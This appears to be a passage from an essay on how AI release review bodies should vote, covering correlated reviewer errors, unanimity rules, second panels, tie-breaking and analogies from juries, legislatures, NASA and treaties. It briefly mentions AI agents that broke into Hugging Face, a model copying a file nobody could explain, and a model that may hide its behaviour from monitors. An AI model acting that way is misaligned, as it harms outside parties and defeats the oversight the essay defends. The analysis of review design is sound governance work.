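| 3 to 2 | 36 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 576 to 1 | 606 to 1 |
| 5 to 0 | 9,216 to 1 | 59 to 1 |

With the blind spot, a vote of four to one is much better evidence of safety than a vote of five to none, because the dissent shows that the test did not mislead everyone. This assumes that reviewers of safe models still err independently. If a good test usually led all five to the right answer about safe models, unanimity would be less suspicious. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where unanimous approval can be weaker evidence when reviewers' errors are more closely linked for bad proposals than for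 good ones.

The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, is said to have acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. *When consensus acquits* defends that rule for courts that may have been captured, since a captured court and an honest one with overwhelming evidence both vote unanimously. An AI review body should not copy the rule literally, because a company could get around it by asking one friendly member to vote no. Instead, the body could respond to a unanimous approval by asking what all five members relied on and having someone run a different test. If each test misses 5 per cent of unsafe models, and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25 per cent.

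Shared errors are easier to measure in AI systems than in people, and review bodies have begun to use AI systems to read records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same items, and the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

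Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different providers, each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and errors were about as strongly correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

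Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Taking the majority of three answers from the same model was barely better than asking it once. Combining models from different families worked better, but their errors were still linked. If reviewers were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were as closely linked as those models' errors, Li and Hai's formula implies that the majority would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, however many reviewers were added. Human reviewers would have the same problem if all five asked the same AI system to summarise the safety case.

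### How unanimity changes votes

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers vote for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that a unanimity rule gives even well-meaning voters a reason to vote against their own judgment. They studied criminal juries that must be unanimous to convict, so convicting an innocent person corresponds to approving an unsafe model.

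Suppose a reviewer doubts that the model is safe, can't talk to her colleagues, and knows that approval needs all five votes. Her vote affects the outcome only if the other four approve. If they are voting honestly, their approvals raise the odds of safety to 9 × 4⁴, or 2,304 to 1. Her own doubt cuts that to 576 to 1, still well above the required 100 to 1, so she should approve the model despite her doubt.

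Every other doubtful reviewer can reason the same way, and if they do, four approvals are no longer strong evidence of safety. In the voting model's equilibrium, doubtful reviewers approve just often enough that none would gain by voting differently, which is about 15 per cent of the time with the numbers used here. The false approval rate is then 0.34 per cent, about ten times the rate under honest voting, and the body still blocks 61 per cent of safe models.

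Requiring unanimity can even lead to more unsafe models being released than a looser rule would. If a false approval were only 40 times as bad as a false block, doubters would approve 27 per cent of the time and the false approval rate would reach 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent under a four-of-five rule. Adding jurors does not solve the problem. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the finding that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity does not approach zero as the jury grows.

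Under a four-of-five rule, the same reviewer's vote matters only when three of her colleagues approve and one rejects. The odds that the model is safe are then 144 to 1. If she doubts the model, they fall to 36 to 1, and if she thinks it is safe, they rise to 576 to 1. Because the cost ratio of 100 lies between those figures, she does best to vote honestly. Under simple majority, she would be tempted to reject a model she thinks is safe, because her vote matters only when the others split two to two, and her favorable judgment would then raise the odds only to 36 to 1. In this example, the rule that fits the costs also gives reviewers no reason to misrepresent what they think.

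Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people, each given a private clue. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

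Reviewers also talk before they vote. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, a two-thirds rule and unanimity. The rules produced clearly different results when groups could not talk, but discussion shrank the differences and improved decisions under every rule. The doubtful reviewer can ask her colleagues what they know instead of inferring it from how they might vote. When other experimenters made communication costly, the differences between rules returned, so the choice of rule may matter more for part-time reviewers who have only one short meeting before a launch.

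The required majority also affects how long members deliberate. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, finds in a theoretical model that impatient members can more easily cut discussion short under simple majority, while stricter rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. This is a good argument for a supermajority, even if requiring one hardly changes how members vote. A company with a launch date may see the longer discussion as a drawback.

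### Abstentions, speaking order and secret ballots

A member who abstains because she has no view adds no evidence either way. In the running example, the odds pass 100 to 1 whenever approvals outnumber rejections by at least two, so three approvals, one rejection and one abstention would justify release. A rule that requires approval from four of the five members would block that release because it treats the abstention as a rejection. Counting only the votes cast avoids this problem, but two members could then approve a model while three abstained. The body should also set a minimum number of approvals.

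Part-time members may abstain because reading a long safety case takes time and they doubt their vote will matter. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) finds that, in a model of large electorates where voting takes effort, such abstention can leave the better option with at most an even chance of winning. A body of five can address this by paying members for their preparation.

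People defer to whoever speaks first, especially if that person is senior. If the other four reviewers always followed the first speaker, the body would be right 80 per cent of the time, no better than one reviewer. To reduce this deference, members can write down a provisional judgement before the discussion, and the most junior can speak first.

A secret ballot protects members from pressure and stops them from copying one another's votes, but a misleading test that they have all read can still lead them to the same mistake. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to hold members to account. A review body could take a secret provisional vote before the discussion and then publish the final votes with each member's reasons.

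### Which decisions deserve a higher bar?

With the same reviewers and starting odds, a simple majority is best if a false approval is between about 2 and 36 times as bad as a false block. Four of five is best from 36 to 576 times, and unanimity is best from 576 to about 9,200 times, if everyone votes honestly. Above that, even five approvals are not enough, and the body should ask for more evidence.

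There is a strong case for requiring many votes to publish a model's weights, because the developer can never get them back. A limited release on the developer's own servers usually needs fewer votes. Some proposals therefore require a simple majority for reversible steps and a supermajority for irreversible ones. But a reversible step can still do permanent damage. OpenAI could stop its agents after they attacked Hugging Face, but they had already broken in. The body should therefore also ask how quickly the developer would notice a problem and whether it could stop the model in time.

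A short emergency pause should have a much lower voting threshold than a release. If two of five members see an immediate danger, a few days' delay will usually do less harm than waiting to convince a third.

### Can anyone measure these numbers?

Nobody knows whether a particular reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, because disasters are rare and false blocks seldom come to light. People will also disagree about how many months of delayed medical research are as bad as an attack on a hospital. Anyone who favours one result can choose the numbers that produce it.

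Choosing a voting rule doesn't require exact numbers, though. If the other figures stay the same, four of five remains best for any accuracy from about 70 to 91 per cent, or for any share of safe models from about 61 to 96 per cent. Li and Hai similarly recommend finding the rules that remain best across the plausible range of costs. In their data, 82 per cent of the improvement over simple majority came from choosing a threshold to suit the costs, and only 18 per cent from allowing for shared errors. Their tasks had known answers, so this is modest evidence about AI safety decisions, but it suggests that a rough estimate of the costs is worth making.

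A review body can also estimate its members' accuracy by giving them cases with known answers, such as models in which researchers have hidden a fault. These scores will probably be too high, because reviewers are likely to do worse on faults that nobody has thought to plant. If reviewers are right 60 per cent of the time, even five approvals would raise the odds of safety only to 68 to 1. If a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, approval requires odds of at least 100 to 1, so the body should approve nothing until it has better evidence.

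Even if a body declines to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be, its voting rule implies an estimate of how they compare. With the odds and accuracy used here, a body that chooses simple majority implicitly accepts that releasing an unsafe model is at most 36 times as bad as holding back a safe one.

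## Is one review body enough?

A developer could send the same decision to a second body instead of requiring more of its five reviewers to agree. OpenAI does something like this, since its releases pass through an internal advisory group, the leadership and a board committee. Whether the second body helps depends on how the developer combines the two bodies' decisions, and on whether the second has information or goals that the first lacks.

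### In sequence or in parallel

Reviewers work in sequence when all of them must approve a step, and in parallel when approval from any one of them is enough. A developer that needs consent from both its board committee and a regulator faces review in sequence, so either one can block the step. A developer that can choose among several licensed auditors faces review in parallel, because it can try another auditor after a refusal.

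Makers of medical devices in the European Union choose among private certifiers. In 2012 undercover reporters for the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant that resembled one its maker had recalled, and found a certifier willing to approve it. A dangerous AI model likewise gets out if any one of several developers releases it.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed both arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), considering managers who choose projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. If each manager approves a project with probability p, two in sequence approve it with probability p², and two in parallel with probability 2p − p². Because p² is lower than p and 2p − p² is higher, review in sequence approves fewer projects, both good and bad, than a single manager would, and review in parallel approves more.

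Suppose two reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Two in sequence | 4% | 36% |
| Two in parallel | 36% | 4% |

If nine in ten models are safe, review in sequence does less harm than review in parallel whenever a false approval is more than nine times as bad as a false block. A difference that large is plausible for the release of a frontier model. It is much less plausible for a research grant, so scientists can reasonably apply to several funders until one says yes.

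If either of two review bodies can order an emergency pause, work continues only while both are willing to let it. A charter could sensibly let either body order a short pause and require both to approve a release.

Sah and Stiglitz also found that reviewers should apply a more lenient standard when all of them must approve a project than when one approval is enough. If all must approve, another reviewer may still catch a bad project, but nobody can rescue a good one that someone has rejected. If two review bodies must both approve a model and each applies the standard it would use alone, they will block more models than either intended.

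Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees that vote. A committee that needs every vote to approve makes the same errors as reviewers in sequence, and one that needs a single vote makes the same errors as reviewers in parallel. A committee can also require any number in between, so the best one is at least as accurate as either. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* also concludes that pure sequence or pure parallel is usually inefficient. Review in sequence saves some work, because later reviewers don't examine what earlier ones rejected. The saving would be small for AI, because if nine in ten models are safe, a second panel would still have to review about 85 per cent of them.

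### Two panels of five, or one of ten

Suppose a developer needs approval from two independent panels of five, each deciding by simple majority. One such panel approves 5.8 per cent of unsafe models and 94.2 per cent of safe ones. Both panels approve an unsafe model with probability 0.058², or 0.34 per cent. They both approve a safe model with probability 0.942², or 89 per cent, so 11 per cent of safe models are blocked.

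The developer could instead put all ten reviewers on one panel. The last column of the table gives the total harm per 1,000 models, assuming the same costs and share of safe models as in the single-panel example.

| Arrangement | False approvals | False blocks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels, each approving by 3 of 5 | 0.34% | 11% | 135 |
| One panel, approving by 7 of 10 | 0.09% | 12% | 117 |
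| One panel, approving by 6 of 10 | 0.64% | 3.3% | 93 |

All three do far better than one panel of five that needs four votes, which scores 304, but most of the gain comes from having ten reviewers. Splitting them into two panels loses information, because each panel passes on only a yes or a no. If one panel votes five to none for release and the other votes three to two against, the developer can't release the model, even though seven reviewers approved it. Yet the developer can release a model that only six reviewers approved, if both panels vote three to two in favour.

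The comparison changes when the panels rely on different evidence. If all ten reviewers trust the test from the earlier example, which wrongly clears 5 per cent of unsafe models, at least 5 per cent will get through under either arrangement. If the second panel uses a different test that also misses 5 per cent, and the two tests' misses are independent, the two panels together let through 1.1 per cent.

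A single ten-member panel that needs seven votes, with half its members relying on each test, would let through 2.8 per cent. When one test fails, the five members it misleads need only two mistaken colleagues to release the model. With separate panels, they would need three mistaken members on the other panel, because they can't outvote it.

The developer could do better still by showing both tests to all ten reviewers. If a warning from either test were enough to make everyone alert, the single panel would let through about 0.34 per cent. So different information justifies a second body only if the first body can't have it or can't use it properly. A regulator, for example, may know about a rival's confidential incident. A second body is also justified if its members have different training or answer to different people, but more reviewers of the same kind belong on the first panel.

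### NASA and the Challenger accident

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) asked how far NASA's organisation was responsible.

Heimann started from the work of Martin Landau, a political scientist who argued in 1969 that duplication in government often protects against failure and is not simply waste. Heimann's theory covers both kinds of error. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. An extra check in sequence makes the first error rarer and the second more common. *Acceptable Risks* also considers the FDA, which politicians likewise press not to hold up useful technology.

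The presidential commission's findings on the accident fit this theory. As the US National Academies recount, the commission found that NASA's extensive and redundant safety programme had become ineffective between the Apollo flights and 1986. NASA had cut its safety staff, and those who remained lacked independence. NASA was also under constant pressure to fly more often. By Heimann's reasoning, an agency that weakens its checks to meet a schedule will have fewer needless delays and more unsafe launches.

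But the launch had formal approval through NASA's four levels of readiness review. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument. A fifth level of review would probably have received the same reassuring report as the fourth.

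The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) instead argues that people at NASA ignored or misinterpreted early warning signs before the Challenger disaster. Engineers and managers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights and gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. If she is right, more reviewers with the same experience would have accepted the damage too. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that her account makes the disaster look inevitable and so excuses the people who decided to launch. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) think earlier studies relied too much on single causes, and instead map how NASA and its contractors made decisions together.

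Heimann's distinction between the two errors holds despite this dispute. It is harder to show that a different number of checks would have saved Challenger, because that depends on what the extra reviewers would have known and whether they would have interpreted it differently. NASA set up a new safety office after the accident, yet lost Columbia in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with that loss as the foam that struck the wing.

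According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA also began to check risk with a different method, a statistical assessment separate from its normal engineering analysis. Progress was slow because NASA had long preferred engineers' judgement to probabilities and had never collected the necessary data. An AI developer that wants a second body to use a different method later may need to start keeping the records that method requires now.

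### What a second chamber adds

The most familiar example of review in sequence is a legislature with two chambers, where in most cases a bill needs the consent of both. According to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that if both chambers represented the same people, the second would be useless at best and at worst would hold up necessary laws.

In *Bicameralism* (1997), the political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money identified two purposes for a second chamber, which are to represent different interests and to improve the quality of laws. A chamber elected by region, for instance, can protect a thinly populated region that would always lose a national vote. The people a bad AI release would hurt are in a similar position if all the reviewers come from the industry.

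A second chamber can also improve a decision by making lawmakers think twice. Vermeule (2011), a law professor at Harvard, groups two-chamber legislatures with other "second-opinion mechanisms", such as review by courts, which protect against decisions that lawmakers make in haste or passion. But a single body can sometimes provide this protection by reconsidering its own decisions. Vermeule proposes that the US Supreme Court should have to decide a point the same way twice before it becomes binding law. An AI review body could similarly vote twice, a week apart, which would cost much less than setting up another panel.

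James Wilson, a framer of the US Constitution, argued that two chambers could make better use of information than one, even if both represented the same voters. Because the chambers deliberate separately, an early speaker who misleads one does not mislead both. This is a reason to keep two review bodies apart until each has reached a provisional view.

Separate bodies also limit the power of whoever sets the agenda, as the legal scholar Saul Levmore argued in 1992. Suppose that among the five reviewers in the invented case, one majority prefers waiting to full release, another prefers monitored release to waiting, and a third majority prefers full release to monitored release. A chair who wants full release can hold the vote between waiting and monitored release first, which monitored release wins, and then put monitored release against full release, which full release wins. A second body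 with its own chair makes this manipulation harder because one person no longer sets the agenda for every vote. A supermajority rule could also stop it.

The last benefit is resistance to capture, which happens when a reviewer comes to serve the party it reviews. James Madison argued in 1788 that with two distinct bodies, a corrupt scheme would need both to agree, and that this protection would be stronger the less alike they were. A company might win over a technical panel with research grants and the prospect of jobs, but the same offers would mean little to a panel of hospital managers and consumer advocates. Sant'Ambrogio (2018), in *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts*, makes a similar case for letting private parties help enforce regulations, since an interest group then has to influence more than the agency. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* also defends overlapping enforcers,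 but only if they are different enough.

### More vetoes, less change

Tsebelis later developed a general theory of veto players, the people or bodies who must agree to a change. He showed that adding a veto player can never make change easier and often makes it harder, especially if the new player's views are far from the others'.

Suppose a developer must test each model for four weeks before release, and two bodies have to agree to any change in that rule. One wants six weeks and the other wants eight, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The first would accept anything between four and eight weeks, and the second anything between four and twelve, so they can agree on a period between four and eight weeks. A third body that wants three weeks would accept only a period shorter than four weeks, so all three could not agree on any change.

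If the third body's ideal were seven weeks, it would accept anything between four and ten, and adding it would make no difference. Tsebelis calls this absorption. Because of it, the number of bodies whose consent a developer needs is a poor measure of how closely they constrain it. OpenAI's safety committee and company board have had mostly the same members, so on many questions they may amount to little more than one veto player.

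Each added veto makes the default outcome harder to change. A second review body makes a release harder if both bodies must consent, but easier if the release goes ahead unless both object. Under the second rule, the developer can advertise two layers of review while having less effective review than before. Similarly, requiring both bodies to consent to any change in safety standards would make it harder for a company to weaken them before a launch, but also harder to strengthen them after an accident. A charter can avoid this by requiring both bodies to agree before the company loosens a standard and letting either one tighten it temporarily.

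### When each reviewer relies on the other

The calculations above assume that reviewers work as hard in two bodies as in one. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned that kind of assumption in a 2004 paper on whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer. He warned that an extra guard may steal from the site, that backups may share a weakness, that people may do less when they expect others to do the work, and that an organisation may take more risks because it feels protected.

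The joints in Challenger's boosters show the first danger. Each joint had a second O-ring in case the first failed, but the cold stiffened both. NASA had formally stopped counting on the second O-ring in 1982, yet some managers and engineers still treated it as a backup.

The second danger is that each reviewer assumes someone else will read carefully. *Too Many Steps of Review?*, in Law & Liberty, gives an example from its author's time as head of a university department. Papers sent to a long list of people for approval sometimes still contained glaring errors.

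Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* shows why this can happen even when the overseers all want good oversight. In his model, checking an agency takes effort, and whatever one overseer learns reaches the others. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to do the checking, and together they may check less than they would all like. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticised earlier work on duplication for ignoring such behaviour and assuming that agencies act the same way however many of them share a task.

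A second review body is particularly tempted to relax because it knows that the first has approved the model. With the figures used above, approval by one panel of five raises the odds that a model is safe from 9:1 to about 146:1. Members of the second panel who trust the first may see little point in reading 300 pages of test results.

A modest drop in reviewers' effort can cancel the benefit of a second panel. If adding the panel reduced each reviewer's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, the two panels together would approve 2.7 per cent of unsafe models and block 30 per cent of safe ones. A single panel of five reviewers with 80 per cent accuracy would do better on both counts if it required four votes to approve a model.

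Understaffing can weaken review just as lack of effort can. Brown and Garlick (2023) studied more than 180,000 bills in 44 American states over ten years. They argue that legislators without enough resources can't properly examine bills from the other chamber, so these legislators trust their colleagues there to have done it. The result, which Brown and Garlick call "parallel bicameralism", is that each chamber's bills reach the governor with little checking by the other. A developer may therefore get more scrutiny from one well-staffed panel than from two that share the same budget.

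Two bodies can also blame each other. In the 1780s, an opponent of the US Constitution writing as Centinel worried that citizens would not know which chamber of the legislature was responsible for what, according to Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Argument Against Bicameralism*. After an accident with an AI model, a technical panel could say it had left the decision about acceptable risk to the trustees, and the trustees could say they had relied on the panel. Each body should therefore publish which questions it answered and which evidence it checked for itself.

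### Three pairings for an AI developer

A technical panel and a public-interest panel could share the review. The technical panel would estimate how likely a model is to cause harm and how well its safeguards work. The public-interest panel, perhaps including a hospital manager, a consumer advocate and someone who runs critical infrastructure, would decide whether that risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it. This panel might notice that a safety case counts losses to customers but leaves out losses to a company like Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in the developer's tests.

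The second panel should not repeat the technical review, because its members would mostly have to defer to the experts and their approval would wrongly look like independent support. They could do much of their work in advance by setting the limits on risk that the technical panel applies to each model, and then only doubtful cases would need to come back to them. In the invented case, the second panel would have nothing to decide if the technical panel found that the copied file was a harmless way to save space. If nobody could explain the file, the second panel would have to decide whether the public should bear that uncertainty. The charter should assign that decision to the second panel, since otherwise each panel could assume that unexplained behaviour is the other's responsibility.

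**A board committee and an outside trust.** A board committee can see a company's plans early and has some authority over its executives, but its members may have a duty to consider stockholders, as Anthropic's directors do. Outside trustees with no financial stake could catch it if the committee gave in to commercial pressure or approved a model before the evidence was complete.

Anthropic has both kinds of body, but its trust can't act as a second reviewer because it has no power over individual releases. Even if it did, the trustees would get most of their information from the company, which also briefs the committee. Of the three pairings, this one adds the least independent information, and its value lies mainly in the two bodies' different loyalties. The trust should therefore rule on whether the committee saw everything it asked for, applied the standard in force when the review began,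 and answered the written dissents, rather than on whether the model is safe. It could send a defective decision back to the committee. A full second review might be worthwhile before the company publishes a model's weights, if the trust could hire its own experts.

**An internal reviewer and a regulator.** An internal safety team knows the model best and can respond within hours. A regulator can compare several companies and is independent of them all. It could recognise that an odd behaviour had preceded an accident at a rival, or that a company had quietly relaxed its own tests. Of the three pairings, these two reviewers differ most in their information and loyalties, but the arrangement usually needs a law and a good deal of public money.

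Some repetition is useful here because the regulator has to find out whether the company's evidence is reliable. The FDA often reanalyses the patient data behind a drug application, whereas European medicines regulators have traditionally relied more on the company's own analysis. An AI regulator could run its own tests in full the first time a developer crosses a capability threshold, and afterwards repeat a random sample of tests that the developer can't predict. Otherwise it could focus on whether the company's review process was sound.

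A regulator that relies entirely on the company's own reviewers adds little. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and some of its own engineers did not know how powerful one of the plane's automatic control systems had become. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Giving the second body a separate question also avoids some needless conflict. Two equally good panels that repeat the same review will sometimes disagree by chance. The panels of five described above would do so on about 11 per cent of models, and the disagreement alone would not show which panel was wrong.

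## What should happen when reviewers cannot agree?

Two panels that disagree about one model in nine need a rule for resolving disagreements, and so do the five reviewers in the hypothetical case, who voted two for release, two against and one for waiting. Without a rule, the reviewers and the company will have to argue about a split vote's meaning shortly before a launch, by which time each side will already know which answer it wants.

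### Ties, splits and silence

A tie occurs within one body, when the members have voted and no option has enough support. One changed vote can end it. A split occurs when two bodies reach conflicting decisions, for instance when a technical panel approves a model and a public-interest panel refuses it. Persuading one member may not resolve a split, so the charter has to specify which body prevails or how the two must try to agree.

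A body can also fail to vote, because the chair leaves the matter off the agenda or members keep asking for another week. Outsiders may not notice this kind of deadlock, since there is no result to report. In the US House of Representatives, party leaders can keep a bill from a vote even if most members support it, but 218 of the 435 members can force a vote by signing a petition. In November 2025 a petition forced a vote on a bill to release government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which passed 427 to 1. A five-member review body could let any two members demand a vote by a fixed date.

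### Who gains from a tie

In July 2021 PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid in 13 American states, filed a change to its market rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when customers need them, and it required many plants that received state support to bid at or above a minimum price. The change exempted some of those plants, according to Morgan Lewis' *PJM's 'Focused' Minimum Offer Price Rule Takes Effect by Operation of Law* (2021). Under federal law, such a filing takes effect if FERC does not act on it within 60 days, as S&P Global explains. One of FERC's five seats was empty, and the four commissioners split two to two on whether the change was lawful. The change therefore took effect on 29 September, according to FERC's *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021).

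Only PJM's opponents had needed to win over a third commissioner. They asked for a rehearing, but FERC let that request lapse too, which counted as a refusal. In December 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the result. Utility Dive reported that this was the first ruling under a law that lets courts review what happens when FERC deadlocks. The law also requires each commissioner to explain their position in writing on the record, so judges can examine the commissioners' reasoning even though FERC itself gave none. Members of a tied AI review body should have the same duty.

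The Federal Election Commission has six members, with no more than three from one party, and most important decisions require four votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members* (2009). If three commissioners want to investigate a campaign and three do not, the commission does not investigate. The tie does not clear the campaign either. *Statement of Commissioner Ellen L. Weintraub* (2022) explains that closing the case also takes four votes, so a case can stay open with nobody able to act on it.

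Even so, a tie helps political groups that ask the commission in advance whether something they plan to do is legal. Inside Political Law's *The FEC Where a Tie Can Be Almost a Win* (2014) advised all but the most cautious of them to treat a three-to-three vote as "a license to go forward", because the same commissioners were unlikely to produce the four votes needed to punish them later.

Both ties help the party under review, because neither PJM nor the campaign needs a decision to do what it wants. This is true even though the ties have opposite legal effects, since the FERC tie let a new rule take effect and the election commission tie blocks an investigation. An AI company that needs the review body's approval to release a model is in a weaker position, because the model stays off the market for as long as the reviewers are deadlocked. But the same company would gain from deadlock if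 the reviewers were deciding whether to withdraw a model it already sells, so it would have good reason to ask for further study.

### The Iran snapback

The UN Security Council can normally impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for them and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, so the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on whether to continue the relief instead.

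Under a procedure called snapback, any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto. Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could no longer use their vetoes to prevent it.

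Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. A later Russian and Chinese proposal to allow more time also failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran say the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was never valid. They argue that the three European governments skipped the agreement's dispute procedure, which by Sedehi's account could take about 50 days and pass through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board. The Europeans had begun that procedure in 2020, but the joint commission never met. The Europeans had earlier objected that Iran itself skipped the procedure when it reduced its compliance after the United States left the agreement. Russia,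 China and Iran also argue that governments that had broken their side of the agreement could not invoke it, and that the resolution containing the snapback expired on 18 October 2025. No court or arbitrator was assigned to decide whether the snapback had been validly triggered.

The dispute has badly weakened enforcement. A sanctions committee of all 15 Council members is supposed to monitor compliance, but Sedehi notes that it needs consensus for every decision, even to adopt an agenda. By September 2026 it had not met in the year since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It also had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to assist it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September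 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members had voted for.

The reversed burden settled whether the sanctions came back, at least for the governments that accept the procedure. But appointing experts, choosing a chair and investigating violations still required agreement. An AI charter with an automatic pause could fail in the same way if the reviewers had to vote again before anyone could check whether the company had stopped. The charter should therefore appoint and fund the monitors in advance, and specify which steps must come before the pause and who decides whether someone has triggered it properly.

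### Inspections that go ahead unless three quarters object

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reverses the burden on a much shorter timetable. Under Article IX, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any site under the suspected state's control. The request goes to the treaty organisation's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 member states at the same time. The director-general starts preparing the inspection once the paperwork is in order.

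The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, and the Council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so any 11 members can ensure it goes ahead by withholding their votes. A member who is absent or undecided in effect supports the inspection. Most Council decisions on matters of substance take two thirds, or 28 votes, according to *Executive Council*, a page from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If an inspection needed that kind of approval, 14 members could prevent it by withholding their votes.

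The treaty also limits abuse of inspections. The inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the Council later examines whether the request was justified. If the request was abusive, the Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the inspection's cost.

Nobody knows how well this would work, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States asked for other kinds of investigation instead, including in Syria and Britain. The rule may have deterred some cheating, but governments may also dislike making a formal accusation that could reveal their intelligence or invite a counter-accusation. In May 2025, 51 states had still not named the points of entry that inspectors should use, so border officials might delay an inspection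 even though the Council could not.

In a body of five, any reviewer could request records or a new test, and the request would go ahead unless the other four all called it abusive within a day. Some tests should be routine or random, so that asking for one isn't taken as an accusation.

### Casting votes and deadlines

A casting vote lets one person, usually the chair, break a tie. In April 2019 the British House of Commons split 310 to 310 over whether to hold more votes on alternatives to the government's Brexit deal. The Speaker, John Bercow, voted no, following the convention that a Speaker does not create a majority for a change when the members have not.

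The chair of an AI review body could follow the same convention and vote against any new step. That would be predictable, but it would only apply the default outcome. A chair who voted on the merits would decide every close case, so the company would concentrate on persuading the chair or influencing the chair's appointment. A casting vote also can't help the five reviewers if release requires four approvals, because when the others split two to two, the chair's vote could bring the approvals only to three.

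A deadline ends the discussion without resolving the disagreement. FERC's 60-day deadline gave PJM a definite answer but left the two commissioners who supported the change with little reason to compromise. Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, though the agency disputed their analysis.

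### When two bodies disagree

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to most European Union laws. If they still disagree after considering a bill twice, they form a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side. The committee has six weeks, or eight with an extension, to write a joint text, which both institutions must then approve. If the committee can't agree on a text, the bill fails.

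In April 2009 a conciliation committee failed to agree on how to revise the EU's working time law. Parliament wanted to end an exemption that let countries allow employees to work more than 48 hours a week, and several governments wanted to keep it. The old law, including the exemption, stayed in force, so those governments had little to lose by refusing a compromise.

Conciliation works best on questions with many possible answers, such as how many customers may use a model or how long a trial should last. It works less well on questions of fact. If one panel thinks a model hides its behaviour from monitors and the other thinks it doesn't, a compromise text may satisfy both and still be wrong.

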